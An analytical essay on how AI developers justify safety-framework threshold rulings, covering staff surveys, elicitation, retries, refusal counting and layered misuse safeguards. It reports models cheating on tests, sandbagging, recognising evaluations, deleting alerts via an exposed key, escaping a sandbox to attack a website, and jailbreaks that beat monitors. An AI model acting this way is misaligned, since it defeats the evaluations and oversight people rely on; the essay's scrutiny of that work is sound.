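| MLE-Bench Revised | Solve 72 problems in the style of data-science competitions | Closer to saturation than the original version |

OpenAI also reported an outside opinion on Sol, the strongest of the GPT-5.6 models. METR normally estimates the length of software tasks a model can complete, but Sol cheated so often in the tests that METR did not consider the estimate robust. Like the developers, METR fell back on judgment. It considered other test results and incident reports that OpenAI had shared, and judged that Sol would not enable fully automated AI research. Full automation is OpenAI's Critical level, so METR's judgment does not directly support a rating below High.

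GPT-6 Astra followed on September 3. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a score of 78.05% on the debugging test, which corresponds to 32 of the 41 bugs. OpenAI said this was below its indicative threshold for High but did not state the threshold in the text, so readers can't tell whether Astra was one bug short of it or nine.

OpenAI's other reservations add little support for its rating. It observed that models still fix only some of the difficult bugs, but those bugs had occupied experienced researchers for so long that a capable engineer might also fix only some. It added that success on NanoGPT does not show that a model can design and operate frontier training runs, though a mid-career engineer would not normally do that alone either. These are real limits on Astra, but they don't place it below the kind of assistant the threshold describes. The rating may have been right,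 but OpenAI's published reasons for it are weak.

### A research intern, then a High rating

Three days after the Astra card, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". OpenAI used the term for a system that can complete clearly specified research tasks under human direction, including tasks that would take a skilled researcher several days. By mid-August, the median member of its research organization was using more than $600 of AI a day at customer prices. Across the organization, agents (models working through tasks with tools) worked 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human labor.

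The announcement is compatible with a rating below High. An intern is junior to a mid-career engineer, and OpenAI's agents needed a lot of steering. Over the previous six months, people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. People still chose the research priorities, and very little of the agents' output was high-level planning. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* interprets the 3.1 figure as the amount of work OpenAI hands to agents, not the number of researchers they could replace. This reading is right because an agent can work for a day and produce nothing useful.

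But the announcement seems to be in tension with the definition of High, which concerns the total impact on research and allows the assistant to work under direction. Several tireless interns might help a researcher as much as one good engineer would. OpenAI said that its findings fit a broad internal impression that agents were "meaningfully accelerating research progress", but it did not explain in the post how this acceleration compared with the High threshold or why it fell short. Without that comparison, no one can confidently call the two statements consistent.

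The rating changed within eleven weeks. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on November 17, accompanied GPT-6.2 Astra, the first model the company had released to customers with a High rating in AI research. Its companion, GPT-6.2 Sol, remained below that level. Mowshowitz (2026), who follows system cards closely, gave OpenAI credit in his detailed review, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, for admitting Astra's High rating, but he doubted that the extra monitoring and alignment checks would be enough when they mattered most.

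A day later, OpenAI published a second post, *Research acceleration* (2026), subtitled "The jagged frontier". OpenAI estimated that in October its agents had completed, unaided, 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Performance varied greatly by type of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported a 75% failure rate on complex code for inference, the process of running a finished model for users.

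The March figure supports the ruling on GPT-5.3-Codex better than the tests OpenAI used at the time. Few managers would call an engineer highly performant if they finished only a quarter of their half-day tasks without help. But the figure covers only work that researchers chose to hand over. They may have given agents harder tasks as the agents improved, or kept back tasks they expected the agents to fail. OpenAI also has to estimate success, and it used an AI classifier to do so for its September post.

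The same figures also leave it unclear why the next model, GPT-6.2 Astra, did count as High, since agents still failed at more than half of these tasks in October. The October data may include little work by GPT-6.2 Astra, or OpenAI may have given more weight to the total benefit for its researchers. The second explanation would fit the framework's wording well, but if it is right, OpenAI should have published an estimate of total benefit for GPT-6 Astra in September, when it relied on individual test results. The later High rating does not show that the September rating was wrong, because the newer model may be better.

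### Anthropic's survey of 16 employees

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 on the same day as GPT-5.3-Codex. Under Anthropic's policy at the time, the relevant threshold was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at the company. If a model crossed that threshold, Anthropic needed strong security and a written case that identified the risks of the model pursuing its own goals and explained how the company had reduced them.

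In the Opus 4.6 system card, Anthropic acknowledged that the model had saturated most of the company's automated tests for AI research, so they could no longer help rule out that it had crossed the threshold. Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. It asked them whether three months of improvements to the model's harness and tools could make Opus 4.6 a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher. In the final count, none of the 16 thought so. They considered the model weak at managing ambiguous tasks over a week and at weighing the company's priorities against each other. Their estimates of how much it raised their own productivity ranged from 30% to 700%, with a median of 100%.

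A median of 100% means the typical respondent felt twice as productive. That is compatible with Anthropic's ruling because its threshold required the model to replace a worker. OpenAI's definition requires only the equivalent of a very good assistant, so the same answer would have been much harder to reconcile with such a ruling.

Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, publicly criticized Anthropic for surveying its own employees rather than an impartial outside group. He also pointed out that five of the 16 employees had first given answers suggesting that the model might need stronger safeguards. Anthropic then asked those five to clarify their views, and it reported no similar conversation with the other 11. Brown did not believe that Opus 4.6 had crossed the threshold or was dangerous to release, but he thought a company should build good habits before the risks become serious.

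Asking people to clarify is reasonable when the question involves a hypothetical tool and a three-month forecast, but Anthropic checked for mistakes in only one direction. If some respondents misread the question and said yes, while others misread it and said no, following up only with those who said yes removes the false alarms but not the false reassurance. Anthropic could have avoided this with little extra effort by asking all 16 respondents the same follow-up questions.

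As an example of his proposed alternative, Brown cited OpenAI-Proof Q&A, an advanced research test that models had not saturated. Five months later, OpenAI dropped the test because it contained unsolvable problems. A low score alone does not show whether a test is hard or broken.

Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI policy organization, accepted Brown's criticism but asked why it did not apply at least as strongly to OpenAI's judgment that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked long-range autonomy. His reply was fair, because both companies had used internal judgment where they lacked a good test, and Anthropic had at least published how many people it asked and what they answered. The reply is weaker against OpenAI's separate ruling on AI research, for which the company had tests, although they later proved poor.

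### How the answers changed with later Claude models

In April 2026, Anthropic published a system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a much stronger model. By then it had restructured its policy, and the threshold concerned the pace of AI progress more than the replacement of a junior researcher. Anthropic still relied mainly on staff judgment to conclude that the model had not crossed the threshold. Its staff had used the model extensively in daily work and did not find it close to substituting for their colleagues, especially senior ones.

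Anthropic also asked 18 employees the question about an entry-level replacement. One thought the company already had one, and four gave the model an even chance of becoming one with three months of work on its harness. Anthropic suspected these numbers would fall if it discussed the answers with respondents, as they had for Opus 4.6, but this time it left them unchanged. By November, the company described its own conclusion that Mythos 5.2 had not met the threshold as uncertain. A day later, it declared in a securities filing that the threshold had been met, based on future models.

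None of this contradicts the ruling on Opus 4.6, which concerned a weaker model and a different threshold. The change from none of 16 employees saying yes to a minority of 18 even counts slightly in the survey's favor. If employees had said no regardless of the model, their answers would be useless as evidence, but some were evidently willing to say yes. Still, Anthropic handled the two sets of answers differently, so it is hard to know how much opinion changed.

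### What staff know and what they stand to gain

Once a company's tests have saturated, the judgment of its staff is the best evidence it has left. Both companies' thresholds refer to jobs, and the people who do those jobs know things about them that nobody has turned into a test. For example, a researcher has to notice that a result is suspicious, or drop a plan that is no longer worth the computing time. Automated tests tend to use short tasks with answers that a program can check, so they mostly miss the weaknesses that Anthropic's staff saw in Opus 4.6, such as trouble with ambiguous week-long work.

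However, employees often own shares in the company and have usually worked on the product. They also know which answer would make a release simpler. The surveys are small too. Even if the 16 employees Anthropic surveyed had been a random sample, finding none who disagreed would be statistically compatible with up to about 17% of all staff disagreeing. A larger survey would narrow that range, but everyone in it would still have an interest in the result.

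People are also poor judges of how much AI helps them. In a randomized trial that METR published in 2025, 16 experienced software developers believed that AI tools had made them about 20% faster, when the tools had made them 19% slower. The tools have improved greatly since then, but the range of answers at Anthropic, from 30% to 700%, suggests that self-assessment is still imprecise. A company whose staff overrate AI, as the developers in METR's trial did, would declare a threshold crossed too early. An interest in releasing the model has the opposite effect. Nobody has measured which effect is larger, so an outsider can't tell whether to adjust the answers up or down to correct for the bias.

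Staff judgment is enough to support a ruling when a model is far from the threshold. In a close case, it is safer to apply the safeguards anyway, as OpenAI did in cybersecurity with GPT-5.3-Codex. Anthropic did something like this with Opus 4.6 by publishing a report on the risk that the model would sabotage the company's work. The report covered much of what Anthropic would have had to put in a written case if the model had crossed the threshold, so the public lost little if the staff survey was wrong. OpenAI left no comparable margin for error in AI research when GPT-6 Astra fell short of a mark that the company did not state.

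OpenAI could check staff opinion against its logs of real research tasks, which cover longer and messier work than most tests and record whether a person had to step in. Before its next model, the company could decide what rate of unaided success, on which kinds of task, would count as High. Employees could still argue that the logs are misleading, but they would have to explain why.

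## Was the model tested in the form that people can use?

Staff surveys and research logs stay inside the company, so critics often rely on outside tests. When such a test suggests that a model crossed a threshold, the developer may reply that nobody uses the model the way the testers did, for example with the filters switched off, a special harness or twenty tries.

Whether this reply works depends on the critic's claim. "The model can break into a defended network" is a claim about capability, which is what OpenAI's thresholds concern. "A criminal with an ordinary account can use the model to break in" is a claim about deployed risk, the danger that remains with the safeguards running. A test with the safeguards removed, as with the invented model Osprey, leaves room to doubt the claim about the criminal but not the claim about capability. The same applies to the OpenAI models that broke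 out of a test in July 2026 and attacked the code-sharing site Hugging Face. ChinaTechNews' *When the sandbox isn’t safe* (2026) reported that they had "no guardrails", but they were evidently able to carry out the attack.

OpenAI has given outside testers models with reduced safeguards. According to the *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK's AI Security Institute received a version of GPT-5.5 that refused less often. CAISI's experts used this version when the launch version refused a cybersecurity request. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* says that OpenAI switched off its biological content filters so that testers could probe dangerous abilities more deeply.

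### Six differences between a test and a product

A test can overstate or understate deployed risk, depending on how its conditions compare with those an attacker would face:

| What differs | The test overstates the risk if | The test understates the risk if |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | The developer has withdrawn the tested version or improved its safeguards | Customers get a stronger version than the testers had |
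| Harness | Attackers could not build one as good | Attackers build a better one |
| Safeguards | They were off, and would have stopped an attacker | They were on, and an attacker finds a way around them |
| Number of attempts | The test allows many tries, but an attacker would get caught after one | The test allows one try, but an attacker can keep trying |
| Computing budget | The testers spent more than an attacker would | The testers stopped while the model was still making progress |
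| Further training | The testers retrained the model in a way that attackers cannot | Attackers can retrain it and the testers did not |

Generous test conditions are much less of a problem if the claim is about capability, because retries and a better harness mostly draw out abilities that the model already has. However, a different version of the model may not have the same abilities, since further training can add new ones as well as reveal existing ones. A developer can also fairly object if the testers gave the model part of the solution.

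Sometimes a test environment accidentally exposes part of the solution. In one of OpenAI's cyber range scenarios, GPT-5.3-Codex had to evade a network's defenses, but it set off too many alarms. It then found a key in a log that the testers had not meant to expose, used the key to delete the alerts, and finished the task. OpenAI fixed the mistake, the model failed on later tries, and the company recorded a failure. That result is reasonable for the skill the scenario was meant to measure, but logs on real networks also contain keys, and OpenAI itself called the trick realistic.

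The version a developer tests can also be weaker than one that people can use. OpenAI generally treated its GPT-5.5 results as a good guide to GPT-5.5 Pro, which uses the same model with more computation running in parallel. It tested Pro separately where it thought the difference might matter. On one biochemistry test, GPT-5.5 scored 1.35 points higher than GPT-5.4, while Pro scored 8.29 points higher. Both gains were far below the 30-point jump that would have prompted further investigation, so the choice of version made no difference here, though it could matter a great deal for a model close to a threshold.

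### What retries do to a score

Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving a task on each attempt, and the attempts are independent. Its chance of succeeding at least once is about 72% in 12 attempts (1 − 0.9¹²) and about 81% in 16. A tester could therefore report 10%, 72% or 81% for the same model on the same task. OpenAI used all three ways of counting across its three cybersecurity tests of GPT-5.3-Codex.

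The number of tries a test should allow depends on the attack. Someone looking for flaws in a program on their own computer can fail in private as many times as they have the time and money for, while someone already inside a bank's network may get caught after the first mistake. A developer can object that one success in 16 tries is weak evidence of what the bank intruder could do, but that objection fails for the person searching on their own computer.

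The formula also assumes that attempts are independent. If a model fails every time for the same reason, more attempts barely raise its chance of success.

A model's score can depend heavily on whether it measures the average success rate across runs or the share of challenges solved at least once. On CyScenarioBench, Irregular's test of long attacks, GPT-5.4 succeeded in 9% of its runs on average but solved 5 of the 11 challenges (45%) at least once. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI reported an average of 28%, with 7 of the 11 challenges solved at least once. A developer could accurately cite the lower figure while a critic cites the higher one.

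Luck also affects results when a model gets few attempts. In April, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.5 had completed the UK institute's simulated corporate attack in 1 of 10 attempts. Its July card for GPT-5.6 lists GPT-5.5 at 2 of 10. One extra success doubles the rate, so the change means little. GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in 7 of 10 attempts, which is harder to attribute to chance.

### An older model that outscored a newer one

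The harness can matter as much as the model. Irregular tested GPT-5.3-Codex in Codex CLI, the command-line program that customers use. It made considerable efforts to get the most out of the model, allowing up to 1,000 turns per challenge, the highest reasoning setting and web search. When the model gave up or asked for hints against its instructions, the testers made it continue. For comparison, Irregular ran the older GPT-5.2-thinking in its own harness:

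| Type of challenge | GPT-5.3-Codex in Codex CLI | GPT-5.2-thinking in Irregular's harness |
|---|---|---|
| Network attacks | 86% | 100% |
| Finding and exploiting flaws | 72% | 80% |
| Evading detection | 53% | 53% |

The older model, GPT-5.2-thinking, did better than GPT-5.3-Codex in Irregular's tests, but worse in OpenAI's. Of the 11 cyber range scenarios that OpenAI ran on both models, GPT-5.3-Codex solved 10 and GPT-5.2-thinking solved 7. Irregular's harness may explain the difference, though GPT-5.2-thinking might just be better at Irregular's kind of challenge. To find out, Irregular would have to run both models in both harnesses, and OpenAI published no such comparison.

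OpenAI also doesn't make clear which harness Irregular used for GPT-5.2-Codex, which scored 68% on network attacks. If Irregular used its own, the rise to 86% with GPT-5.3-Codex reflects a change of harness as well as model.

The scores for GPT-5.3-Codex come from Codex CLI, which customers do use, but OpenAI could not treat them as the most the model can do, because attackers can write their own harness. The model's failure to solve any CyScenarioBench challenges should also be interpreted cautiously. GPT-5.4 later solved five of them, even though it did slightly worse than GPT-5.3-Codex on OpenAI's cyber range. GPT-5.4 may have been better at long attacks, or Irregular may have improved its setup between the two tests.

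### How much better elicitation can add

Studies of other tasks suggest that elicitation can change scores a lot. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) cites a 2025 forecasting study in which Claude Sonnet 3.5 solved 33% of the problems in a software engineering test with light elicitation and 62.2% with stronger elicitation. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers test AI models, notes METR's finding that elicitation made much more difference than the model version on some tasks. A mediocre score from a basic harness is therefore weak evidence that a model is below a threshold.

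When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, its *GPT-5 System Card* rated the model below High in cybersecurity. It reported that GPT-5 did about as well as o3 on capture-the-flag challenges and could not solve any cyber range scenario unaided. Eight days after launch, de Moor and Ziegler (2025) reported much stronger results in *XBOW Unleashes GPT-5’s Hidden Hacking Power, Doubling Performance*. Their company, XBOW, sells automated security testing. Its harness gives a model specialized tools and uses a coordinator to direct several agents that split the work.

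On XBOW's internal tests, the system's pass rate rose from 55% to 79% when GPT-5 replaced a combination of Anthropic and Google models. The company also repeated a run against real websites whose owners had invited testing, and the GPT-5 version broke into nearly twice as many in the same time.

These results don't contradict OpenAI's, and XBOW said it was not disputing OpenAI's assessment. OpenAI compared GPT-5 with o3, while XBOW compared it with models from other companies. XBOW had a commercial reason to praise a system built around its own harness. Irregular evaluated GPT-5 separately and concluded that it was smarter than earlier models but "still falls short of being a dependable offensive security tool".

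XBOW's result is still relevant to the High threshold, because its agent automatically found and exploited flaws in live websites. OpenAI could answer that flaws in web applications have limited value for attacks that cause severe harm. That is a better answer than objecting to the harness, because XBOW was a customer using its own harness, and OpenAI should expect such use after a release.

OpenAI had correctly warned, as it usually does, that the results were probably lower bounds. A company that believes this should also leave a margin between its test scores and the level at which it would apply safeguards. *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* argues more broadly that developers get too little capability out of their models in testing and publish too little for outsiders to estimate the shortfall. That criticism applies here, because OpenAI did not say how much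 a better harness might add to the scores.

### Where the testers stopped

A test also has to end at some point. CAISI found that GPT-5.3-Codex was still making meaningful progress on difficult cybersecurity tasks after 50 million or more tokens (the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes) and tens of hours of analysis. The UK institute later gave GPT-5.5 up to 50 million tokens for each short task and 100 million for each simulated network, and the model's performance kept improving up to those limits.

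If a model's score is still rising when the testers stop, that score is a lower bound on its capability. The developer can still argue that the extra computation would cost most attackers too much. This is a reasonable claim about deployed risk, but it weakens as prices fall. Irregular found that each success on CyScenarioBench cost 2.7 times as much with GPT-5.4 as with GPT-5.5. A developer who argues from cost should state the price and estimate who could pay it.

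For GPT-5.6, OpenAI began reporting scores at several levels of effort instead of a single number, which helps readers judge the defense. If scores flatten well below the threshold as effort increases, the developer has good evidence that a larger budget would not help much. If they are still rising at the highest level tested, an attacker with more money may get further than the testers did.

### Counting a refusal as a success

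When a model refuses a test question, the testers don't learn whether it knew the answer. OpenAI therefore counts refusals as successes when it decides whether a model has crossed a threshold. It does the same with "safe completions", in which the model gives only a partial, harmless answer.

On a 60-question test of the practical know-how behind biological weapons, whether GPT-5.4 exceeded OpenAI's indicative threshold of 80% depended on how refusals were counted. The model scored 65% when they counted as failures and 83.8% when they counted as successes. These scores imply that it declined about 19% of the questions and answered about 80% of the rest correctly. If it had done equally well on the questions it declined, it would have scored almost exactly at the threshold.

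OpenAI's rule assumes that the model would have answered every declined question correctly, so it probably overstates capability. When a threshold triggers precautions, overstating capability is safer than understating it. A developer that uses this rule accepts that refusals can hide a dangerous ability, so it cannot consistently dismiss an outsider's capability test on the grounds that the outsider removed the model's refusals.

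A model can still refuse requests when the filters around it are switched off, because it has also been trained to refuse. SecureBio tested GPT-5.5 without the biological filters, but the model refused so often on one set of practical tasks that SecureBio could draw only limited conclusions. The versions it tested also differed slightly from the one OpenAI released, so SecureBio planned to repeat the tests on the released model.

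### Google's reply that the model was old

The Star's *AI bots told scientists how to make biological weapons* (April 2026), republished from the New York Times, described more than a dozen conversations in which chatbots gave experts alarming biological advice. The experts wrote their own prompts and chose which conversations to share, so this was not a controlled test. Kevin Esvelt, a genetic engineer at MIT, sometimes posed as a crime writer or an ethicist. Another scientist asked Google's Deep Research tool for a step-by-step protocol for making a virus that had once caused a pandemic, and received 8,000 words. He thought the answer was partly inaccurate but could still have significantly helped someone with bad intentions.

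Google replied that Esvelt's conversations came from an earlier Gemini model and contained only public, harmless information. It added that its newest models would no longer answer the more serious requests, including the one for the virus protocol.

If true, this is a good answer to concerns about what the public can get from the newest Gemini today. But it does not rebut a claim about the earlier model, which Google had also released. It also suggests only that the newer models refuse more often, not that they have less knowledge of viruses.

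After giving Google's reply, the article cited a new report that found the company's latest model worse than other leading chatbots at refusing high-risk biological prompts. This finding makes Google's reassurance less convincing but does not refute it, because the article does not say that the report reran the same conversations. In August, The Next Web reported that Cisco researchers had bypassed the safeguards of Gemini, ChatGPT and Claude on biological questions, but this was also a different test.

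Google had given a similar answer in March to an investigation by CNN and the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group. The investigators opened accounts as 13-year-olds and asked ten chatbots for help planning violent attacks. Eight gave it, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Chatbots Fail Safety Tests*, which put the total at more than 700 responses. Google said that the investigators had used an older model, and that its own review found that the current model responded appropriately to the vast majority of prompts. The version did matter, because the test measured refusals rather than a capability threshold. But outsiders would need the prompts and answers from Google's review to check its claim.

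Developers release new models while careful outside studies are still running, as they did during the laboratory trial of novices. They can therefore truthfully reply that almost every such study tested an old model. If that reply were enough on its own, almost no careful study could count against a developer. A better reply would be to run the outside testers' prompts on the current model and publish the results.

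The old model may also still be available. When the Times asked Claude about a crop disease, Claude refused to answer and suggested switching to an earlier version. Anthropic said this was intentional, because older models are less likely to provide harmful information. That is a sensible argument about capability, but the earlier version described the best conditions for the disease to destroy thousands of acres of a crop.

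### When a model recognizes the test

A model may behave differently if it realizes that it is being tested. Apollo Research had caught GPT-5.3-Codex deliberately doing badly on some questions about its abilities. GPT-5.5 was the first OpenAI model in which Apollo tested for this behavior and found none. However, in one of these tests, where a high score would have had bad consequences for the model, 52% of samples showed clear signs that the model suspected its alignment was being tested, and some named the kind of test. GPT-5.5 may have answered honestly because it recognized the test, and it might underperform in one that it did not recognize.

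Across Apollo's wider set of tests, such suspicions appeared in 22.1% of GPT-5.5's samples, up from 11.7% for an early version of GPT-5.3-Codex. These figures count only suspicions that the models wrote in their reasoning, so they could miss cases where a model recognized a test but didn't write that down.

A model can hide an ability it has, which makes low scores harder to trust. This gives developers little reason to dismiss a high score, because a model cannot demonstrate an ability it lacks unless it cheats.

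To make tests of behavior harder for a model to recognize, OpenAI takes real conversations with an earlier model and has the new model write the final reply. In these simulations, GPT-5.6 Sol almost never reasoned about how it would be graded, though it did so much more often in some artificial tests. The method works because the conversations are ordinary, but few customers ask a model to attack a hardened network. To test that ability, testers still have to set up a situation that the model may recognize as a test.

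## Were the required safeguards already in place?

A developer may accept that a model needs safeguards but reply that they were already in place at release. This denies premise 4 of the accusation, that the required safeguards were missing. OpenAI took this position on misuse of GPT-5.3-Codex, which it treated as High in cybersecurity.

A developer that says the required safeguards were already in place is making three claims: that the safeguards existed at release, that they covered the risk named in the framework, and that they were strong enough. Some of these claims can be true while others are false. For example, if a developer had filters on its website but not on its API, the safeguards existed but didn't cover API customers. If the filters ran everywhere but a patient amateur could get past them in an afternoon, they were weak.

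### Grok 4 and the question of existence

Of the three claims, the existence of safeguards should be the easiest to prove, but xAI struggled to prove it in 2025. The company released Grok 4 in July without a system card. Boaz Barak of OpenAI and Samuel Marks of Anthropic publicly criticized how xAI had handled safety. A pseudonymous user of the forum LessWrong reported that, without any jailbreak, Grok 4 had given detailed answers to requests for help with weapons, and concluded that it had no meaningful safeguards.

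Dan Hendrycks, who advises xAI on safety, replied that the company had tested the model for dangerous capabilities. That answered the complaint that xAI had done no testing, but a capability test is not a safeguard. In August, about six weeks after the launch, xAI published a model card that described filters for requests about biological and chemical weapons. The card does not show that these filters were running in July.

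One user's conversations can't show what every customer could get. But a plainly worded harmful request is about the simplest test of a safeguard, and a company with working filters could answer a user's report by publishing the date it switched on each one. xAI had a different defense, because its safety framework was still a draft when it released Grok 4. A critic could fairly call the release careless, but would have had trouble naming a binding promise that xAI broke.

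### Four layers around GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI had much better evidence that its safeguards existed. It published the system card for GPT-5.3-Codex on launch day, February 5, 2026, and described four layers of protection against misuse in cybersecurity:

| Layer | What it does | Weakness that OpenAI reported |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | Teaches the model to decline harmful actions, such as stealing passwords from someone else's system | The model broke policy in about 5% of test cases drawn from real use |
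| Monitoring | A fast classifier picks out cybersecurity content, and a reasoning model then judges how dangerous it is | On hard examples, the reasoning model caught 77.8% of risky prompts and 88.8% of risky responses |
| Account enforcement | Adds up warning signs for each account, so that OpenAI can restrict or ban the user | False alarms can delay the discovery of real attackers |
| Identity checks | Make frequent users of risky functions prove who they are if they want to keep them | Vetting can fail, and banned users can return under new names |

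The monitor feeds the account enforcement layer. When it flags a session, automated systems examine it more closely, and people review some of the most serious cases. OpenAI tuned the monitor to catch as much as possible, accepting many false alarms. On the hard examples, only 24.1% of the responses it flagged were risky. The share would differ in ordinary traffic, but OpenAI warned that reviewers could face a "needle-in-a-haystack" problem.

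### What the layers covered

OpenAI's framework concerns severe harm, so the company designed the safeguards against sustained campaigns by capable attackers. It treated phishing, basic malware and opportunistic ransomware as conventional abuse outside this threat model. A critic who got GPT-5.3-Codex to write a phishing email would therefore have found a fault in the product, but would not have shown that the safeguards fell short of what the High threshold requires.

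Coverage was less complete for requests that could help either attackers or defenders. OpenAI divides these into low-risk and high-risk requests. The model fully answers the low-risk ones, which include educational questions and ordinary security work. High-risk requests include complex exploitation techniques and searching for flaws at scale. Any logged-in user could use these high-risk capabilities by default, and only those who used them often had to verify their identity. The identity check therefore came after the first high-risk uses, while a program open only to vetted customers would have checked users beforehand.

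An attacker might also split a campaign into steps that each look harmless. OpenAI listed this among the remaining risks and called it under-studied. A monitor that classifies one message at a time is unlikely to detect such a plan, though a record of all the account's activity might reveal it.

OpenAI's documents also leave some doubt about what the monitor did at launch. In the February card, OpenAI described a system to "monitor and block" unsafe prompts and responses. In the card for the next model, GPT-5.4, it wrote that with GPT-5.3-Codex it had relied on signals about each user to identify suspicious activity, then switched those users to a weaker model. It said it had "now developed" blocks on individual messages, which it applied to some products and customers.

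If the later description is right, a first harmful request to GPT-5.3-Codex had to get past the model's own refusals, but the monitor might not have blocked it. The safeguards still existed, and a user who kept going could lose access to the stronger model. But a protection that builds up over time is less effective against someone who needs only a few answers.

All four layers address misuse by people. OpenAI had not fully implemented misalignment safeguards for internal use, and argued that it was not required to.

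### What red-teamers found

Before launch, OpenAI had red-teamers spend 3,526 hours attacking the monitor to find its weaknesses. They spent 1,375 of those hours looking for universal jailbreaks, which are single prompting methods that defeat the protections across many different harmful requests. OpenAI gave the testers six sample requests and received 21 submissions. Six submissions worked on all six requests and counted as complete universal jailbreaks. Another 14 worked on at least four and counted as partial.

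This comes to about 229 hours of work for each complete jailbreak, but the average is misleading. OpenAI observed that the more skilled groups found universal jailbreaks faster, while less skilled groups spent longer and reported none. The safeguards evidently slowed weaker attackers. The framework mainly addresses attackers who can run a serious campaign, who are more likely to resemble the skilled groups.

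In the remaining 2,151 hours, the testers looked for dangerous content that the monitor failed to flag. They filed 279 reports, and OpenAI confirmed 132 of them as missed detections after two experts had agreed on each. This count doesn't give the monitor's failure rate, because it leaves out the dangerous messages that the monitor caught during the search. But someone searching deliberately could find a confirmed miss about every 16 hours.

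The red-teamers attacked the monitor while it was attached to earlier models, from GPT-5.2-thinking to GPT-5.2-Codex. OpenAI expected the newer model to make little difference to the results, but it also changed the monitor's settings and the underlying policy during the campaigns. The red-teamers' monitor was set to block dangerous messages, so they may have faced a stricter system than customers did. That would make their successes more worrying. It matters less for the missed detections, because the monitor also has to recognize dangerous content before anyone can act against an account.

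The UK AI Security Institute tested the safeguards separately, also with the monitor set to block. In about 10 hours of manual work, its staff developed a universal jailbreak that succeeded on 77.8% of a set of harmful cybersecurity requests within 200 tries each. (The monitor's 77.8% score on risky prompts is an unrelated result that happens to be the same.)

### What 200 tries can hide

As in capability tests, a high score after many retries can hide a low success rate per try. If every request was equally hard and the tries were independent, each with a probability p of success, then

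1 − (1 − p)²⁰⁰ = 0.778

which gives p ≈ 0.0075, or about 0.75% per try. An attacker would need 133 tries on average to get one harmful answer.

The requests were probably not equally hard. At the other extreme, the jailbreak might have worked on the first try for 77.8% of them and never for the rest, which would produce the same published score. If the tries were independent, 0.75% is the lowest average success rate per try that fits the result, because uneven difficulty can only raise that average. OpenAI could settle the matter by publishing the success rate for a single try.

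The difference matters because each failed try gives OpenAI another chance to notice the attacker. If all requests were equally hard and each failure carried a 1% chance of losing the account, the attacker would get an answer before losing the account about 43% of the time. With a 10% chance per failure, this would fall to about 7%. A government tester would not be banned after 50 suspicious messages, so the institute's result leaves out account bans, the safeguard that retries are most likely to trigger.

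Account enforcement would be far less effective against someone who spread their attempts over many accounts, and OpenAI acknowledged that banned users might return. Its effectiveness also depends on how quickly a flag leads to action, because an automated script can send 200 messages before a person has reviewed the first.

### Was the remaining risk small enough?

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group found that the safeguards sufficiently minimized the risk, as the framework requires. The company judged that the jailbreaks found in its own red-teaming should not delay the launch, and said it would fix them. It gave three main reasons for accepting the risk that other jailbreaks remained: new universal jailbreaks would be hard to find, people who found one would still face detection and enforcement, and OpenAI could use its bug bounty and rapid response to fix any that became public.

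Critics replied that six complete jailbreaks suggest many more that nobody has found. They argued that if government testers needed only about 10 hours to find one that worked across most of the test set, the safeguards would do even worse against attackers who tailored their prompts and worked in several steps. In the critics' view, OpenAI was relying on inconvenience and on a shortage of skilled people who want to cause severe harm.

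The critics are more convincing about how hard it is to get past the safeguards. Ten hours might discourage casual users, but it is little time for a state or a criminal group planning a major attack. A typical criminal would need longer, because the institute's staff are unusually good at this work and their experience with earlier OpenAI models may have helped them, but the safeguards are meant to stop capable attackers too.

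OpenAI's point about enforcement is stronger for failed attempts than for successful ones. Account enforcement depends on flags from the monitor, and a jailbreak that evades the monitor may also prevent a flag. For example, if refusal training alone stops 90% of harmful requests, the monitor alone catches 78%, and the two fail independently, 2.2% of harmful requests get through unnoticed. If requests that get past refusal training are also more likely to evade the monitor, the share could be as high as 10%. OpenAI published results for individual layers of GPT-5.3-Codex's protection but no figure for how often all of them failed together.

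The bug bounty and rapid response help mainly with jailbreaks that somebody reports or posts, but an attacker planning a serious operation has a strong reason to keep a working jailbreak secret.

OpenAI's best argument comes from its threat model, in which a major intrusion takes many steps and a single harmful answer is of limited use. If the institute's jailbreak worked on only 0.75% of tries, a campaign with 50 steps that each needed a new success would take more than 6,000 tries, giving OpenAI thousands of failures to notice. This makes the decision to release GPT-5.3-Codex defensible, but the argument relies on a low success rate, which OpenAI did not publish, and on prompt action when attempts are flagged.

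The evidence therefore shows that the misuse safeguards existed and made attacks harder, but not that they were sufficient. OpenAI may have had better evidence in its internal safeguards report, but it published only a summary because some details could help attackers.

### The same question about Claude Opus 4

Anthropic had faced a similar decision in May 2025, when it could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 had crossed the company's threshold for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It therefore released the model with its ASL-3 protections, which included classifiers that check conversations in real time and can block them, rewards for people who report universal jailbreaks, and tighter security against theft of the model. Anthropic published a report on these protections at launch, so there was little room for a dispute like the one over Grok 4.

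Anthropic aimed the classifiers narrowly at these weapons, which suited its threshold. A jailbreak on another subject would therefore provide little evidence about whether the company had kept its promise.

Soon after the launch, FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests AI safeguards, reported that one of its researchers got long, detailed instructions for a chemical weapon from the model in about six hours. The protections were meant to cover this area. FAR.AI had other AI models judge how useful the instructions were, which is weaker evidence than a review by chemists. Still, the result counts against any claim that the protections would hold for long against an expert.

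Unlike OpenAI's less specific framework, Anthropic's policy called for red-teaming to show that attackers with realistic access and resources were highly unlikely to obtain dangerous help consistently. One success in six hours shows that a skilled person could obtain such help, but not how consistently, or whether the answers would work in a laboratory. Critics could test Anthropic's claim by repeating the attack on a range of requests and having specialists grade the answers.

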